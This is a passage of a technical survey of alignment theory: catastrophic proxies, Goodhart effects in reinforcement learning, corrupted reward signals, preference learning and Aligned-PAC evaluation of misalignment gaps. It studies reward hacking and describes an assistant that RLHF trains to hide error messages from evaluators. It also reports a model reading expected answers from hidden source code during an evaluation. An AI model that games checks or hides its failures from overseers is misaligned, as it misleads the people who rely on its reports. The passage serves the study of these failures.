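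Perfect states, those with value 1, provide some protection. If $m$ states are perfect and $f$ takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy can pass exactly when $\beta\ge(m+1)/|X|$. Each perfect state raises this threshold by $1/|X|$, because no state can score above 1 and a catastrophic proxy must therefore score every perfect state below 1. A state worth 0.999 provides no protection, because the proxy can still score a bad state above it.

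The theorems show only that a catastrophic proxy exists among those that pass, not that one is likely. Suppose that exactly one of the four railway values is wrong, that each is equally likely to be the wrong one, and that the wrong value is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The agent prefers the crash only if the crash's value is the wrong one and is above 0.9, which has a probability of 2.5%.

With 20 switches there are about a million states, and a test with $\beta=1\%$ permits about 10,000 errors. If the errors are random in the same way and the best true value is still 0.9, one of the wrong states will almost certainly have the highest score. The agent then ends up in an effectively random state. That state is rarely the worst one, but it may still be bad if most switch settings cause crashes.

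In the continuous version, states are points in $[0,1]^n$, and both functions are continuous and take both the values 0 and 1. The test requires the two to differ by more than $\alpha$ with probability less than $\beta$, under a sampling distribution that has a density. For every $f$ and all positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$, some catastrophic proxy passes this test. The proof constructs one by adding a spike to $f$ at its worst point, narrow enough that sampling almost always misses it.

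Limiting how steep the functions are would help in a world with few dimensions. Suppose neither $f$ nor $g$ can change by more than $K$ per unit of distance. A catastrophic proxy must equal 1 at some point where $f$ is 0, so the functions differ by more than $\alpha$ at every point within $(1-\alpha)/2K$ of it. In one dimension, with $K=10$, $\alpha=0.1$ and uniform sampling, this region covers at least 4.5% of the world, so a test with $\beta=0.045$ rules out all catastrophic proxies. In ten dimensions, the guaranteed region is less than a trillionth of the world, which no realistic sample would hit.

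Cross and colleagues describe their spiked proxy as "not particularly natural". They expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned, and they note that estimating the risk would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training produces. They still recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers.

### Proxies that leave nothing out

Neth points out that omitting attributes is only one way to simplify an objective. A designer who knows that $x$ and $y$ both matter, but not how much, might add them up. A designer who cares about one attribute might measure a correlated one instead.

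Cross and colleagues respond to the first of these cases with *tradeoff proxies*, which increase with every attribute that people care about but can weigh them differently. If the feasible region is bounded, an $\eta$-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when people value some Pareto-optimal state at $\eta$ or less, where a state is Pareto-optimal if no feasible change raises one attribute without lowering another. For example, a restaurant agent whose proxy increases with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

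In Neth's example with happiness and beauty, the corner with $x=4.25$ and $y=0$ is Pareto-optimal, so some tradeoff proxy leads there and does as much damage as omitting beauty. A weighted sum leads there only if happiness has at least 19 times the weight of beauty. Doubling the weight on happiness leads to $x=3.74$ and $y=2.74$, and utility falls only from 6.64 to 6.47. Mentioning every attribute also rules out some bad outcomes, such as $x=y=0$, because the agent always ends up on the Pareto frontier.

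### Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for an intended return that first rises and then falls as optimisation of the proxy continues. It explains this pattern using the geometry of the possible visit counts, which form a convex region with flat sides and deterministic policies at its corners. An optimiser that follows the steepest ascent in proxy return moves in a straight line until it reaches a side, then turns and continues along it. If the angle between the proxy and intended rewards (the angle $\theta$ that decided whether a proxy was hackable) is below 90 degrees, the intended return rises on the first stretch, but it can fall after any turn.

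The program-repair agent shows this if tampering has a proxy reward of 1.25 instead of 2 and the agent starts by choosing each action a third of the time.

| Stage | Tamper | Repair | Wait | Proxy return | Intended return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| Waiting reaches zero | 56% | 44% | 0% | 11.4 | 4.4 |
| Highest proxy return | 100% | 0% | 0% | 12.5 | 0 |

At first the agent waits less, and repairs and tampers more. Once it no longer waits at all, it can raise the proxy return further only by replacing repairs with tampering.

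To estimate how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated random grid worlds, trees and other small environments with up to 512 states. In each they drew two reward functions at random, used one as the intended reward, and made a series of proxies by mixing the two in different proportions. The intended return dropped in 19.3% of about 30,000 data points. Nearly all of these proxies are hackable, but in most cases the intended return did not drop. The 19.3% includes drops of any size. It also depends on how the researchers generated the proxies, and real designers' mistakes are not random mixtures.

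Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the rewards is at most $\theta$. Let $\tilde r$ be the part of the proxy reward that affects the ranking of policies, and let $\pi_i$ and $\pi_{i+1}$ be successive policies. Training should stop at $\pi_i$ as soon as

$$\frac{J_{\tilde R}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{\tilde R}(\pi_i)}{\|F^{\pi_{i+1}}-F^{\pi_i}\|}<\sin(\theta)\,\|\tilde r\| .$$

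The left side is the proxy gain per unit of change in visit counts. When it falls below the threshold, performance would get worse on at least one reward within the permitted angle. For the repair agent, the angle is 71 degrees, and the rule stops training in the second row of the table. Continuing would be justified only if the designer could guarantee an angle below about 11 degrees.

The rule prevented a drop in every experiment, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The repair agent also stops early, at an intended return of 4.4 when 10 is attainable. If the true angle is larger than the designer assumed, the guarantee no longer holds. Neth suggests a simpler policy that needs less information, which is to watch whether things are getting better or worse overall and stop when they get worse. This assumes that people notice in time and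 can still switch the system off.

All these environments are small. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that in complex worlds, a sufficiently capable maximiser causes a catastrophe unless its proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also argues that an agent of limited capability can still do good with an imperfect proxy. The catastrophe claim is stronger than an existence result because it concerns proxies in general, not just one constructed to produce a failure.

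### Low error and high regret

A learned reward can be accurate on average and still lead to a policy with high regret, a problem that Fluri and colleagues (2024) call an error-regret mismatch. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) gives a general bound that explains it. Let $u$ be the intended objective, $\tilde u$ the proxy, $x^*$ the best option and $\hat x$ the option with the highest proxy score. Then

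$$u(x^*)-u(\hat x)\le\inf_x\big([u(x^*)-u(x)]+[u(x)-\tilde u(x)]\big)+\sup_x\big(\tilde u(x)-u(x)\big).$$

The first term is small if there is at least one good option that the proxy does not greatly underrate. The second is the largest amount by which the proxy overrates any option, and maximising the proxy tends to select options that it overrates. With the original proxy reward of 2 for tampering, the two terms for the repair agent are −10 and 20, so the bound equals its actual regret of 10.

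In the same situation, if the proxy is wrong only about tampering, and tampering makes up 0.01% of the training data, the proxy's mean squared error is only 0.0004. Fully optimising the proxy still produces the same regret.

A low enough error does guarantee low regret if the data cover every combination of state and action. If each combination makes up at least a fraction $d$ of the data, a mean absolute error of $\epsilon$ allows an error of at most $\epsilon/d$ on any one of them, and a regret of at most $2\epsilon/d$ per step. With $d=0.0001$, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 per step requires a mean error below 0.000005. Large environments contain far rarer combinations, which makes the required accuracy unattainable in practice.

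A reward error that is small in every state can still do a lot of harm if the agent can collect the extra reward at every step. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that give a small reward for an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards the real one. For example, a delivery robot might earn 1 for each parcel and deliver one every 20 steps, an average of 0.05 per step. If the proxy also gives 0.06 for each step at the depot, and each delivery requires one step there, delivering parcels earns 0.053 per step. Staying at the depot earns 0.06, so the policy that maximises the proxy never delivers anything.

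Whether an error does harm can also depend on the starting policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes proxies that rank the best answer first but give a mediocre score to a bad answer that the model already produces more often. Training can then stall near the bad answer, which no theorem about the proxy's maximum would reveal. Suppose the model initially gives the best answer 1% of the time and the bad one 30% of the time, and the proxy scores them 1 and 0.8, with all other answers scoring 0. With softmax probabilities, the first gradient step raises the bad answer's logit 22 times as much as the best answer's.

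### Evaluating fewer qualities than matter

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) claims that hacking is unavoidable whenever an evaluation omits some of the qualities that matter. In its model, an agent divides a limited amount of effort among $N$ qualities, with diminishing returns on each. People give quality $i$ the weight $w_i$. The agent gives an unmeasured quality the weight $(1-\lambda)w_i$ and a measured one $\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i$, where $r_i$ is the quality's weight in the evaluation and $\lambda$ is the evaluation's influence on the agent. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities and produces less value than an ideal agent would. The core idea comes from Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 result in economics about employees with several tasks.

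The proof is sound, but it shows less than the claim suggests. For example, if two qualities matter equally but only one is measured, with $\lambda=0.5$, $r_1=w_1$ and quality proportional to the square root of effort, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the measured quality. It still achieves 95% of the ideal value, the same as an agent with 10% less effort that splits it equally. Wang and Huang count this as reward hacking, but Laidlaw and colleagues would do so only if the result were worse than the reference policy's.

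The proof also covers only evaluations that ignore some qualities completely, while the formal condition requires only that the evaluation reduce $N$ qualities to fewer numbers. A single score equal to the intended total meets that condition but causes no distortion. Wang and Huang reply that a single score controls only one direction in the space of qualities, but in their model people's preferences are a weighted sum, which has only one direction of improvement.

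Their index for predicting hacking before deployment has a related problem. It predicts too much effort on any quality that the evaluation overweights. But effort is limited, so a quality can get too little if another is overweighted more. For example, if three qualities are equally important, the evaluation gives two of them weights of 1.2 and 5, and the other assumptions are unchanged, the slightly overweighted quality receives 12% of the effort instead of the ideal third.

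Wang and Huang also argue that hacking gets worse without limit as agents acquire more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If a fifth of all pairs interact, 100 tools produce at least 1,090 qualities and 1,000 tools at least 100,900. An evaluation with five checks per tool would cover at most 46% of the qualities with 100 tools and 5% with 1,000. Wang and Huang then assume that lower coverage always means greater distortion, which is false in their model. If the evaluation covers nothing, all the agent's weights shrink by the same factor and it allocates its effort perfectly. Under the assumptions of the two-quality example, the loss relative to the ideal is about 5.4% at 46% coverage but 2.1% at 5%.

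## Whether the intended objective can be learned from feedback

The theorems about optimising a wrong objective take the proxy as given. A designer can instead have the system learn the intended objective from people's behaviour or judgements. More data makes such learning more precise, but some wrong objectives will fit perfectly however much data of the same kind the system receives.

### Behaviour fits many goals

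Suppose a user postpones a security update every day. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy, $\pi=p(R)$. Even a perfect record of the user's behaviour fits all of these pairs:

| What the user wants | How the user decides |
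|---|---|
| To avoid the update | Always takes the best action |
| To install the update | Always takes the worst action |
| Nothing in particular | Postpones, whatever the goal |
| To install the update | Gives too much weight to today's inconvenience |

Every reward function fits every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. Observing the policy is therefore not enough to identify the last pair as the right one, even though most people would guess it.

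*Inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour, usually avoids this problem by assuming that people act optimally or make only random errors. Under either assumption, someone who postpones the update every day must dislike it. Observing the user in more situations may not help, because the planner can account for the behaviour there too.

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that this rule does not select the right pair:

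1. Take the simplest pair that fits. Applying its planner to its reward function gives the policy, which takes only a few more instructions.
2. A few further instructions turn the policy into any of the first three kinds of pair in the table. For the first kind, the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
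3. These artificial pairs are therefore almost as short as the simplest pair.

Simplicity does not determine the sign of the reward either. Adding one minus sign in front of the reward function and another inside the planner leaves the policy unchanged because the two cancel.

The proof ignores small differences in program length, which can matter. If each extra bit halves a pair's probability, a pair that is ten bits shorter is about 1,000 times as probable. But nothing in the theory ensures that the pair with the right sign is the shorter one. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the artificial ones. One of their reasons is that a realistic planner has to specify the size of every human bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate and for wine.

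"Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" concludes that the designer has to add *normative assumptions* about what counts as a mistake or which goals are plausible. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must already share some such assumptions. The paper's theorem does not prevent a designer from building them in.

### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

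If the designer knows how goals produce the data, much of this ambiguity disappears. What remains may not matter, according to Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward function would produce in unlimited quantity, and let $g(R)$ be what the designer wants to compute from it, such as an optimal policy. The data are sufficient if

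$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\ \Longrightarrow\ g(R_1)=g(R_2).$$

For example, suppose three outcomes A, B and C are worth either 10, 9 and 0 or 10, 1 and 0. A person who never makes mistakes ranks them the same way in both cases. This ranking is enough for an agent that can choose any outcome directly, but not for one that must choose between B and a coin toss between A and C. The coin toss is worth 5 on average, which is worse than B in the first case and better in the second.

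Random errors in judgement would help in learning the objective. The usual model of comparisons, often called *Boltzmann rationality*, assumes that a person prefers one outcome to another with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the difference in value. The person then prefers A to B 73% of the time if A's value is higher by 1, and 99.99% of the time if it is higher by 9. If people's errors follow this formula, the frequencies from unlimited comparisons determine the return of every possible course of events, up to a constant that does not affect the optimal policy.

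Ambiguity about the reward that is harmless in one environment may matter in another. If a door is locked while a robot learns, the data are consistent with any reward for walking through it. The robot doesn't need to know that reward until someone unlocks the door.

### Faulty reward signals

An agent that receives its rewards directly has a similar problem if the signal is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading. In the paper's model, the agent observes $\hat R(s)=C_s(R^*(s))$, where $R^*$ is the true reward and the corruption function $C_s$ can differ from state to state.

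Suppose the robot has 100 steps and spends each one either in the shower, where the sensor reads 1, or baking cakes, where it reads 0. The sensor might be right, or the true rewards might be reversed. The readings are the same in both cases, so the robot behaves the same way in both. If it spends $n$ steps in the shower, its regret is $100-n$ if the sensor is right and $n$ if the rewards are reversed. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least 50, half the regret of the worst possible policy.

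The general proof uses the same idea. For rewards between 0 and 1, it replaces the true reward $R^*$ with $1-R^*$ and changes the corruption function so that the readings stay the same. A policy's returns in the two worlds then add up to the number of steps. If every reward function and every kind of corruption is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

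An agent can perform badly even when corruption is rare. Everitt and colleagues construct environments in which at most two states are corrupted and most states have fairly high rewards. With 100 states that might be corrupted, the average regret can still reach 0.99 per step, where 1 is the highest possible reward. This holds even for an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true reward. The state that looks best may be the worst, and the agent cannot check because it can observe a state's reward only while in that state. This is a worst case, though. If good states greatly outnumber corrupted ones, a quantilizer, which picks at random among high-scoring options, rarely picks a corrupted one.

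The agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe them from other states. Suppose at most $q$ states give false readings. If the agent can observe each state's reward from more than $2q$ states, a majority vote gives the right answer, so five states are enough when $q=2$. A single state known to be reliable is also enough to correct a false reading. For example, a supervisor in the kitchen could tell the robot that standing in the shower is worthless. But a majority vote fails if most of the states used to observe a reward give the same false reading.

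### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the people who rate an AI system's work may miss some of what it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Each evaluator sees only the output, forms a belief about what happened, and compares courses of events by their expected return under that belief. If what happened fully determines the output, standard training with unlimited comparisons maximises how good the work looks, $J_{\text{obs}}$, instead of the true return $J$.

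Suppose half of all installations succeed. A success is worth 10, a failure with a visible error is worth 0, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −2, because the user then relies on broken software. When no error appears, the evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked. The evaluator therefore estimates the value of such an output as $0.8\times10-0.2\times2=7.6$.

| Policy | How good it looks | True return |
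|---|---|---|
| Show errors | 3.8 | 5 |
| Hide errors | 7.6 | 4 |

Training therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which a policy makes people overestimate it more. They also describe *overjustification*, in which a policy gives up real value to stop people underestimating it. For example, suppose the assistant can prove a success with a long log, but having to read the log lowers its value to the user by 1. A logged success is worth 9 and appears to be worth 9. An unlogged success is worth 10 but appears to be worth only 7.6, so training favours the log.

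Lang and colleagues prove that whenever training produces a suboptimal policy in this setting, evaluators on average overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than the truly best policy. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the average amounts by which evaluators overestimate and underestimate a policy's return, so that $J_{\text{obs}}-J=E^+-E^-$. The trained policy's apparent return $J_{\text{obs}}$ is at least as high as the best policy's, but its true return $J$ is lower. Its $J_{\text{obs}}-J$ is therefore larger, which requires a higher $E^+$ or a lower $E^-$.

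The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly which policy the assistant followed and reasoned perfectly. An evaluator who knew that the assistant always hides errors would put the chance of success at 50% and value the output at 4, its true average. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic.

A designer who knows the evaluators' beliefs could account for them but might still be unable to determine the intended objective. In the example, the designer can learn from the ratings only that outputs without errors are worth 7.6 on average. Values of 10 for a success and −2 for a hidden failure fit this, but so do values of 7 and 10, which would make a hidden failure better than a success. If the designer also has ratings of logged successes and knows that a log lowers an output's value by 1, they can work out that a success is worth 10, which removes the ambiguity. Lang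 and colleagues find that, in general, the remaining ambiguity ranges from none to enough to allow arbitrarily high regret. In their small experiments, modelling what evaluators could see sometimes improved the results.

### When a means looks like an end

Even evaluators who see everything can mislead a learner that misinterprets their choices. People often prefer something because of what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* shows that standard preference learning can treat such a means as an end and produce the worst possible policy.

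The paper's three-state example can be pictured as a holiday. Each day at home, a traveller who tries to leave has a 10% chance of succeeding. The traveller then spends a day at the airport and a day at the beach before returning home. The intended rewards are 0 at home, −1 at the airport and 13 at the beach. Each trip, including the wait at home, takes 12 days on average and earns 12, so the best policy earns an average of 1 per day.

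Suppose people compare single steps from the same starting point, and judge each by its reward plus the future reward they expect. The standard method assumes that they judge only the reward. With unlimited data, it therefore learns the value of being in each state (its expected future reward relative to the long-run average) instead of the state's reward:

| State | Intended reward | Learned reward |
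|---|---|---|
| Home | 0 | 0 |
| Airport | −1 | 10 |
| Beach | 13 | 12 |

Under the learned reward, staying at the airport forever earns 10 per day, while taking trips earns 1.8. The resulting policy never leaves the airport and earns −1 per day under the intended reward, the lowest possible.

As with the delivery robot that stayed at the depot, a small error in the learned reward can cause failure. If the learned reward is a weighted average of reward and value, a weight of about 20% on value is enough to keep the traveller at the airport, or about 2% if trips begin on only 1% of days and the beach is worth 103. The theorems cover only this three-state environment, but the paper predicts similar failures wherever valuable ends are rare and the means to them are easy to repeat. A learner that correctly modelled how people choose could in principle separate reward from value, although the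 paper suggests that perfect separation may be too difficult in practice.

### Biased and limited labels

Gaikwad (2025), in the working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, asks how much data a learner needs when feedback is biased on a fraction $\alpha$ of prompts. The proof compares two worlds in which opposite answers are better on those prompts. Let $v$ be the value at stake there, and let $b$ be the size of the bias. After $n$ comparisons, Gaikwad claims that the expected loss in the worse world is at least

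$$\frac v4\exp\big(-n\,\alpha\,\kappa\big),\qquad \kappa=4b\,\operatorname{artanh}(2b).$$

The proof does not match the setup. Suppose $b=0.1$, and answer A is better in one world and answer B in the other. In the first world, the labels favour the better answer, A, 60% of the time. In the second, they favour the better answer, B, only 40% of the time, so they again favour A 60% of the time. The labels are identical in the two worlds, but the proof assumes they are opposite.

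If the labels are identical in the two worlds, no amount of data can tell the worlds apart. The losses in the two worlds add up to $v$, so at least one of them is at least $v/2$. If the labels are opposite, as in the proof, they reflect the intended objective, with some noise, and the bound quickly becomes negligible as comparisons are added. For $\alpha=5\%$ and $b=0.1$, it falls below 0.5% of $v$ after 1,000 comparisons. A bound that shrinks this quickly does not support the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins".

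Gaikwad also proposes an oracle that identifies the affected prompts. This would work if the labels were opposite, but if they were identical, the learner would still not know which answer was better and would need correct labels from another source.

Accurate feedback can also carry too little information. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) treats a human evaluator as a communication channel with limited capacity. Suppose a person has one of 1,024 equally likely intentions, which takes 10 bits to specify, and the feedback conveys at most 5 bits. Cao's bound then implies that the system chooses the wrong intention at least 40% of the time, however many labels it trained on. But this assumes a new intention in every case. If many cases share the same intention, the system can combine their feedback.

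### Which goals are learnable

In the strongest positive result, the labels are correct by assumption. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* studies a learner that selects one of several answers a language model gives to each prompt. The true reward $r^*$ is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and it belongs to a known class of reward functions. The language model is the reference policy, and on almost every prompt, each of its answers is good with probability at least $p$.

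The learner trains on $m$ prompts, each with $k$ correctly labelled answers. Given a new prompt with $k$ fresh answers, it must select a good one with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The learner must meet this standard with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training sample. A class is *alignment learnable* if one algorithm can do this for every reward function in the class, every distribution of prompts and every such reference policy. Finite values of $k$ and $m$ must be enough for any $p$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

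The *alignment dimension* measures how freely the good answers can vary within the class. Take $d$ pairs of answers, each pair belonging to some prompt, and choose a winner in each pair. The class *shatters* the pairs if, for each of the $2^d$ ways of choosing winners, it contains a reward function that accepts every winner and rejects every loser. The alignment dimension is the largest $d$ for which the class shatters some set of $d$ pairs. The main theorem is that a class is alignment learnable exactly when this dimension is finite.

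Suppose the answers are numbers, and the good ones are those below an unknown threshold that differs from prompt to prompt. No reward function in this class accepts 7 and rejects 3, so the class cannot shatter even one pair and its dimension is 0. If any candidate is good, the smallest one is, so the learner can choose it without any training data. The learner still doesn't know the thresholds for new prompts, so guessing a threshold and picking any answer below it may fail. For example, if the guess is 6, the true threshold is 4.5 and the candidates are 4 and 5, the learner could choose 5, which is above the true threshold.

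Suppose that any subset of $N$ possible answers to a single prompt may be good. Two shattered pairs for the same prompt cannot share an answer, because some choice of winners would require that answer to be both good and bad. The dimension is therefore $N/2$, rounded down. If there are infinitely many prompts and any subset may be good for each, the dimension is infinite and the class is not learnable, because the labels for one prompt give no information about the others.

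For classes of finite dimension, the paper's algorithm learns to compare answers and then holds a tournament:

1. Pick two random answers to each training prompt, and discard the pair if both are good or both are bad.
2. Train a comparator on the remaining pairs to predict which answer is good.
3. For a new prompt, compare every pair of candidates and select the one with the most wins.

The comparator only has to be right when exactly one answer in the pair is good. If 5 of 24 candidates are good, each good one beats all 19 bad ones, while each bad one can beat at most the other 18, so a good answer wins the tournament.

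If each draw has a 20% chance of being good, the simple formula $k\ge\ln(1/\varepsilon)/p$ gives 24 draws for a 99% chance of at least one good answer. The actual chance with 24 draws is 99.5%, and 21 would be enough. The full guarantee must also allow for errors by the comparator, so for $\varepsilon=0.01$ the theorem uses 27 draws, which form 351 pairs, and requires the comparator to err on at most about one random pair in 70,000. The required number of training prompts grows roughly as $k^2/\varepsilon$ (here about 73,000) times the sum of the dimension and $\ln(1/\delta)$, with an unspecified constant and further logarithmic factors. The paper leaves the smallest sufficient number open.

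The theorem is compatible with the negative results because its assumptions exclude them.

| Assumption | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Labels are true | Unknown planners, faulty sensors, hidden errors and biased comparisons, because each label states correctly whether an answer is good |
| The reward is 0 or 1 for a single answer | The traveller stuck at the airport, because no answer has value only as a step towards another |
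| The true reward is in a class of finite dimension | The no-free-lunch theorem, which allows every reward function, and proxies that must omit something people care about |
| The reference policy is often right, and the learner selects only from its answers | Catastrophic proxies that overrate only states that ordinary sampling almost never reaches |

The first assumption is the hardest to meet. The paper notes that its binary rewards match those used in training with automatic checks, such as program tests. But if a check accepts some wrong answers, the labels show whether an answer passes the check rather than whether it is correct, and the theorem guarantees only answers that pass. An agent that reads the expected result from hidden source code, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation, would satisfy that guarantee.

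The assumption that the reference policy is often right also limits what the learner can achieve. If the model gives a good answer to some prompts only once in a million draws, the formula requires about 4.6 million draws per prompt for a 99% chance of a good one, and the tournament would have to compare more than ten trillion pairs. Developers often collect comparisons between two answers of varying quality instead of labelling many answers as either good or bad. The paper leaves open which classes of reward functions a learner can align to from such comparisons.

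## Alignment as generalisation across many requirements

The theorem on the alignment dimension assumes that one reward function from a known class captures everything the designer wants. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua drop that assumption in their October 2026 paper. In their framework, *Aligned-PAC learning*, the designer's intention is a large collection of separate requirements, and training covers only some of them. Alignment then depends on whether success on the training requirements carries over to the rest. People can write down individual requirements, such as stopping completely at a stop sign, unlike the single verifier that the 2020 definitions of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues relied on.

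### A task as a distribution over requirements

For a requirement $t$, write $\ell_t$ for its loss, $\mathcal D_t$ for its distribution of situations and $\tau_t$ for its threshold. A model $h$ meets the requirement if its expected loss $L_t(h)$ on those situations is at most $\tau_t$. The task is a probability distribution $\mathcal T$ over requirements, and the aim is to find a model that minimises the probability of violating one:

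$$\Pr_{t\sim\mathcal T}\big[L_t(h)>\tau_t\big].$$

The general definition allows other ways of scoring a model against each threshold. Ordinary PAC learning is the special case with one requirement, scored only by expected loss.

The paper's main example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating people. Imitation is a natural proxy for safe and comfortable driving, but people often roll through stop signs. It also puts most of the weight on routine driving. On a wide road, drivers keep slightly different positions in the lane, and a model loses a little whenever its predictions don't match that spread exactly. These small losses occur constantly, while hazards are rare. Suppose that one scene in 10,000 contains a hazard, and that the loss in such a scene is simply the chance of hitting it:

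| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on routine scenes | 0.100 | 0.102 |
| Loss on hazards | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Average loss | 0.1000 | 0.1020 |

Model A has the lower average loss, although it hits half of all hazards. Model B would have the lower average only if more than about one scene in 250 contained a hazard.

Aligned-PAC would split this objective into two requirements. One could limit the average imitation loss in ordinary driving to 0.11, and the other could limit the chance of a collision to 0.02 on a distribution made up only of hazards. Both models meet the first requirement, but only B meets the second. Imitating routine driving more closely no longer helps A, because A already meets that requirement and gets no credit for doing better. If the two requirements are equally likely under $\mathcal T$, the violation probability is 0.5 for A and zero for B. The designer can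 give the hazard requirement this much weight however rare hazards are on real roads.

The learner draws $n$ requirements from $\mathcal T$ and can use at most $m$ examples in total, deciding as it goes how to divide them among the requirements. More examples show more accurately how well the model meets known requirements, but only more requirements can reveal something the designer wanted but training left out.

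### The misalignment gap

Before asking how to train such a model, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua ask how to check a finished one. They assume that all losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, and measure the average squared violation over a distribution $\mathcal Q$ of requirements:

$$V(h;\mathcal Q)=\mathbb E_{t\sim\mathcal Q}\Big[\max\{L_t(h)-\tau_t,\,0\}^2\Big].$$

The *misalignment gap* is $G(h)=V(h;\mathcal T)-V(h;\mathcal T_{\text{tr}})$, where $\mathcal T_{\text{tr}}$ gives equal weight to each training requirement. A large positive gap means the model looks better on the training requirements than it is overall.

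A small gap does not guarantee that a model's violations are small. A model that misses every requirement by 0.5 has an average squared violation of 0.25 on both the training requirements and the whole population, so its gap is zero. If the gap and the average violation on the training requirements are both small, then the average violation on the whole population is also small.

The simplest way to estimate the gap is to draw $N$ fresh requirements from $\mathcal T$ and $N$ from the training list, test the model on $k$ new examples of each, and subtract one average from the other. With $N=\lceil 8\ln(4/\delta)/\varepsilon^2\rceil$ and $k=\lceil 1/\varepsilon\rceil$, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true gap with probability at least $1-\delta$. Estimating the gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 3,506 fresh requirements and a total of 70,120 examples across both samples.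 These numbers do not depend on the size of the model, because the model is fixed before the test begins.

An accuracy of 0.1 is coarse on this scale, because an average squared violation of 0.1 could mean that the model violates a tenth of all requirements by the maximum amount, or that it violates every requirement by about 0.32.

### Why the simple estimate is expensive

The number of examples grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$ because the test has a bias that more requirements cannot remove. Suppose a model makes an error on exactly half the situations in some requirement, and the threshold is also one half. The true violation is zero, but in a small sample the error rate will sometimes be above one half and sometimes below. The score counts any excess but ignores any shortfall, so with $k$ examples per requirement it averages $1/(8k)$ instead of zero, which is 0.0125 when $k = 10$. The bias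 need not cancel when the two averages are subtracted, since the model's error rate may be well below the threshold on the training requirements and right at the threshold on the others.

A second estimator reaches a low bias more cheaply. It starts with a rough score based on one example per requirement, then adds a series of corrections. The correction at level $j$ uses $2^j$ examples of one requirement, split into two halves with average losses $A$ and $B$. Writing $f$ for the squared violation at a given average loss, the correction is

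$$\Delta_j=f\Big(\frac{A+B}{2}\Big)-\frac{f(A)+f(B)}{2}.$$

Each correction equals, on average, the change in the score when the number of examples doubles. In the example with an error rate of one half, the rough score averages 0.125. The first correction is −0.125 when the two examples disagree, which happens half the time, and zero otherwise, so it averages −0.0625 and halves the bias. The next correction halves the bias again.

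Sharing examples makes the procedure more efficient. If one half of the sample is too high by chance and the other too low, these errors cancel in the overall average, leaving at most $(A-B)^2/4$. This remainder shrinks fast enough as the samples grow that the corrections with the largest samples need only a few repetitions. The procedure repeats the whole calculation and takes the median to guard against an unlucky run. In total, it needs on the order of $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ requirements and the same order of examples.

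Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can improve on this rate, either in the number of requirements or in the number of examples. For requirements, they consider a model that meets some perfectly and fails the rest completely, with a training list that happens to contain only requirements it meets. The gap then equals the share of requirements in $\mathcal T$ that the model fails, so the evaluator has to estimate a proportion from a random sample. Even an evaluator who knows the model's exact loss on every requirement drawn needs at least $\ln(1/\delta)/(192\varepsilon^2)$ requirements, for $\varepsilon$ up to 1/24. A similar construction, in which the evaluator has to distinguish two nearly equal error rates, gives a lower bound of $\ln(1/\delta)/(768\varepsilon^2)$ examples.

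The rates match, but the constants differ greatly. For an accuracy of 0.01 with 95% confidence, the lower bound is about 156 requirements, while the simple method uses about 350,000. The constants also reverse the ranking of the two estimators in practice. With the allocation in the paper's proof, the multilevel method needs about 1.05 million fresh requirements and 4.05 million examples for an accuracy of 0.1. It uses fewer examples than the simple method only when the accuracy is finer than about 0.0015, and always uses about 300 times as many fresh requirements. Requirements are probably scarcer than examples, since someone has to write each one. Tuning the constants might improve the method considerably, since those in the proof were not chosen to be small.

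### Certifying that few requirements fail

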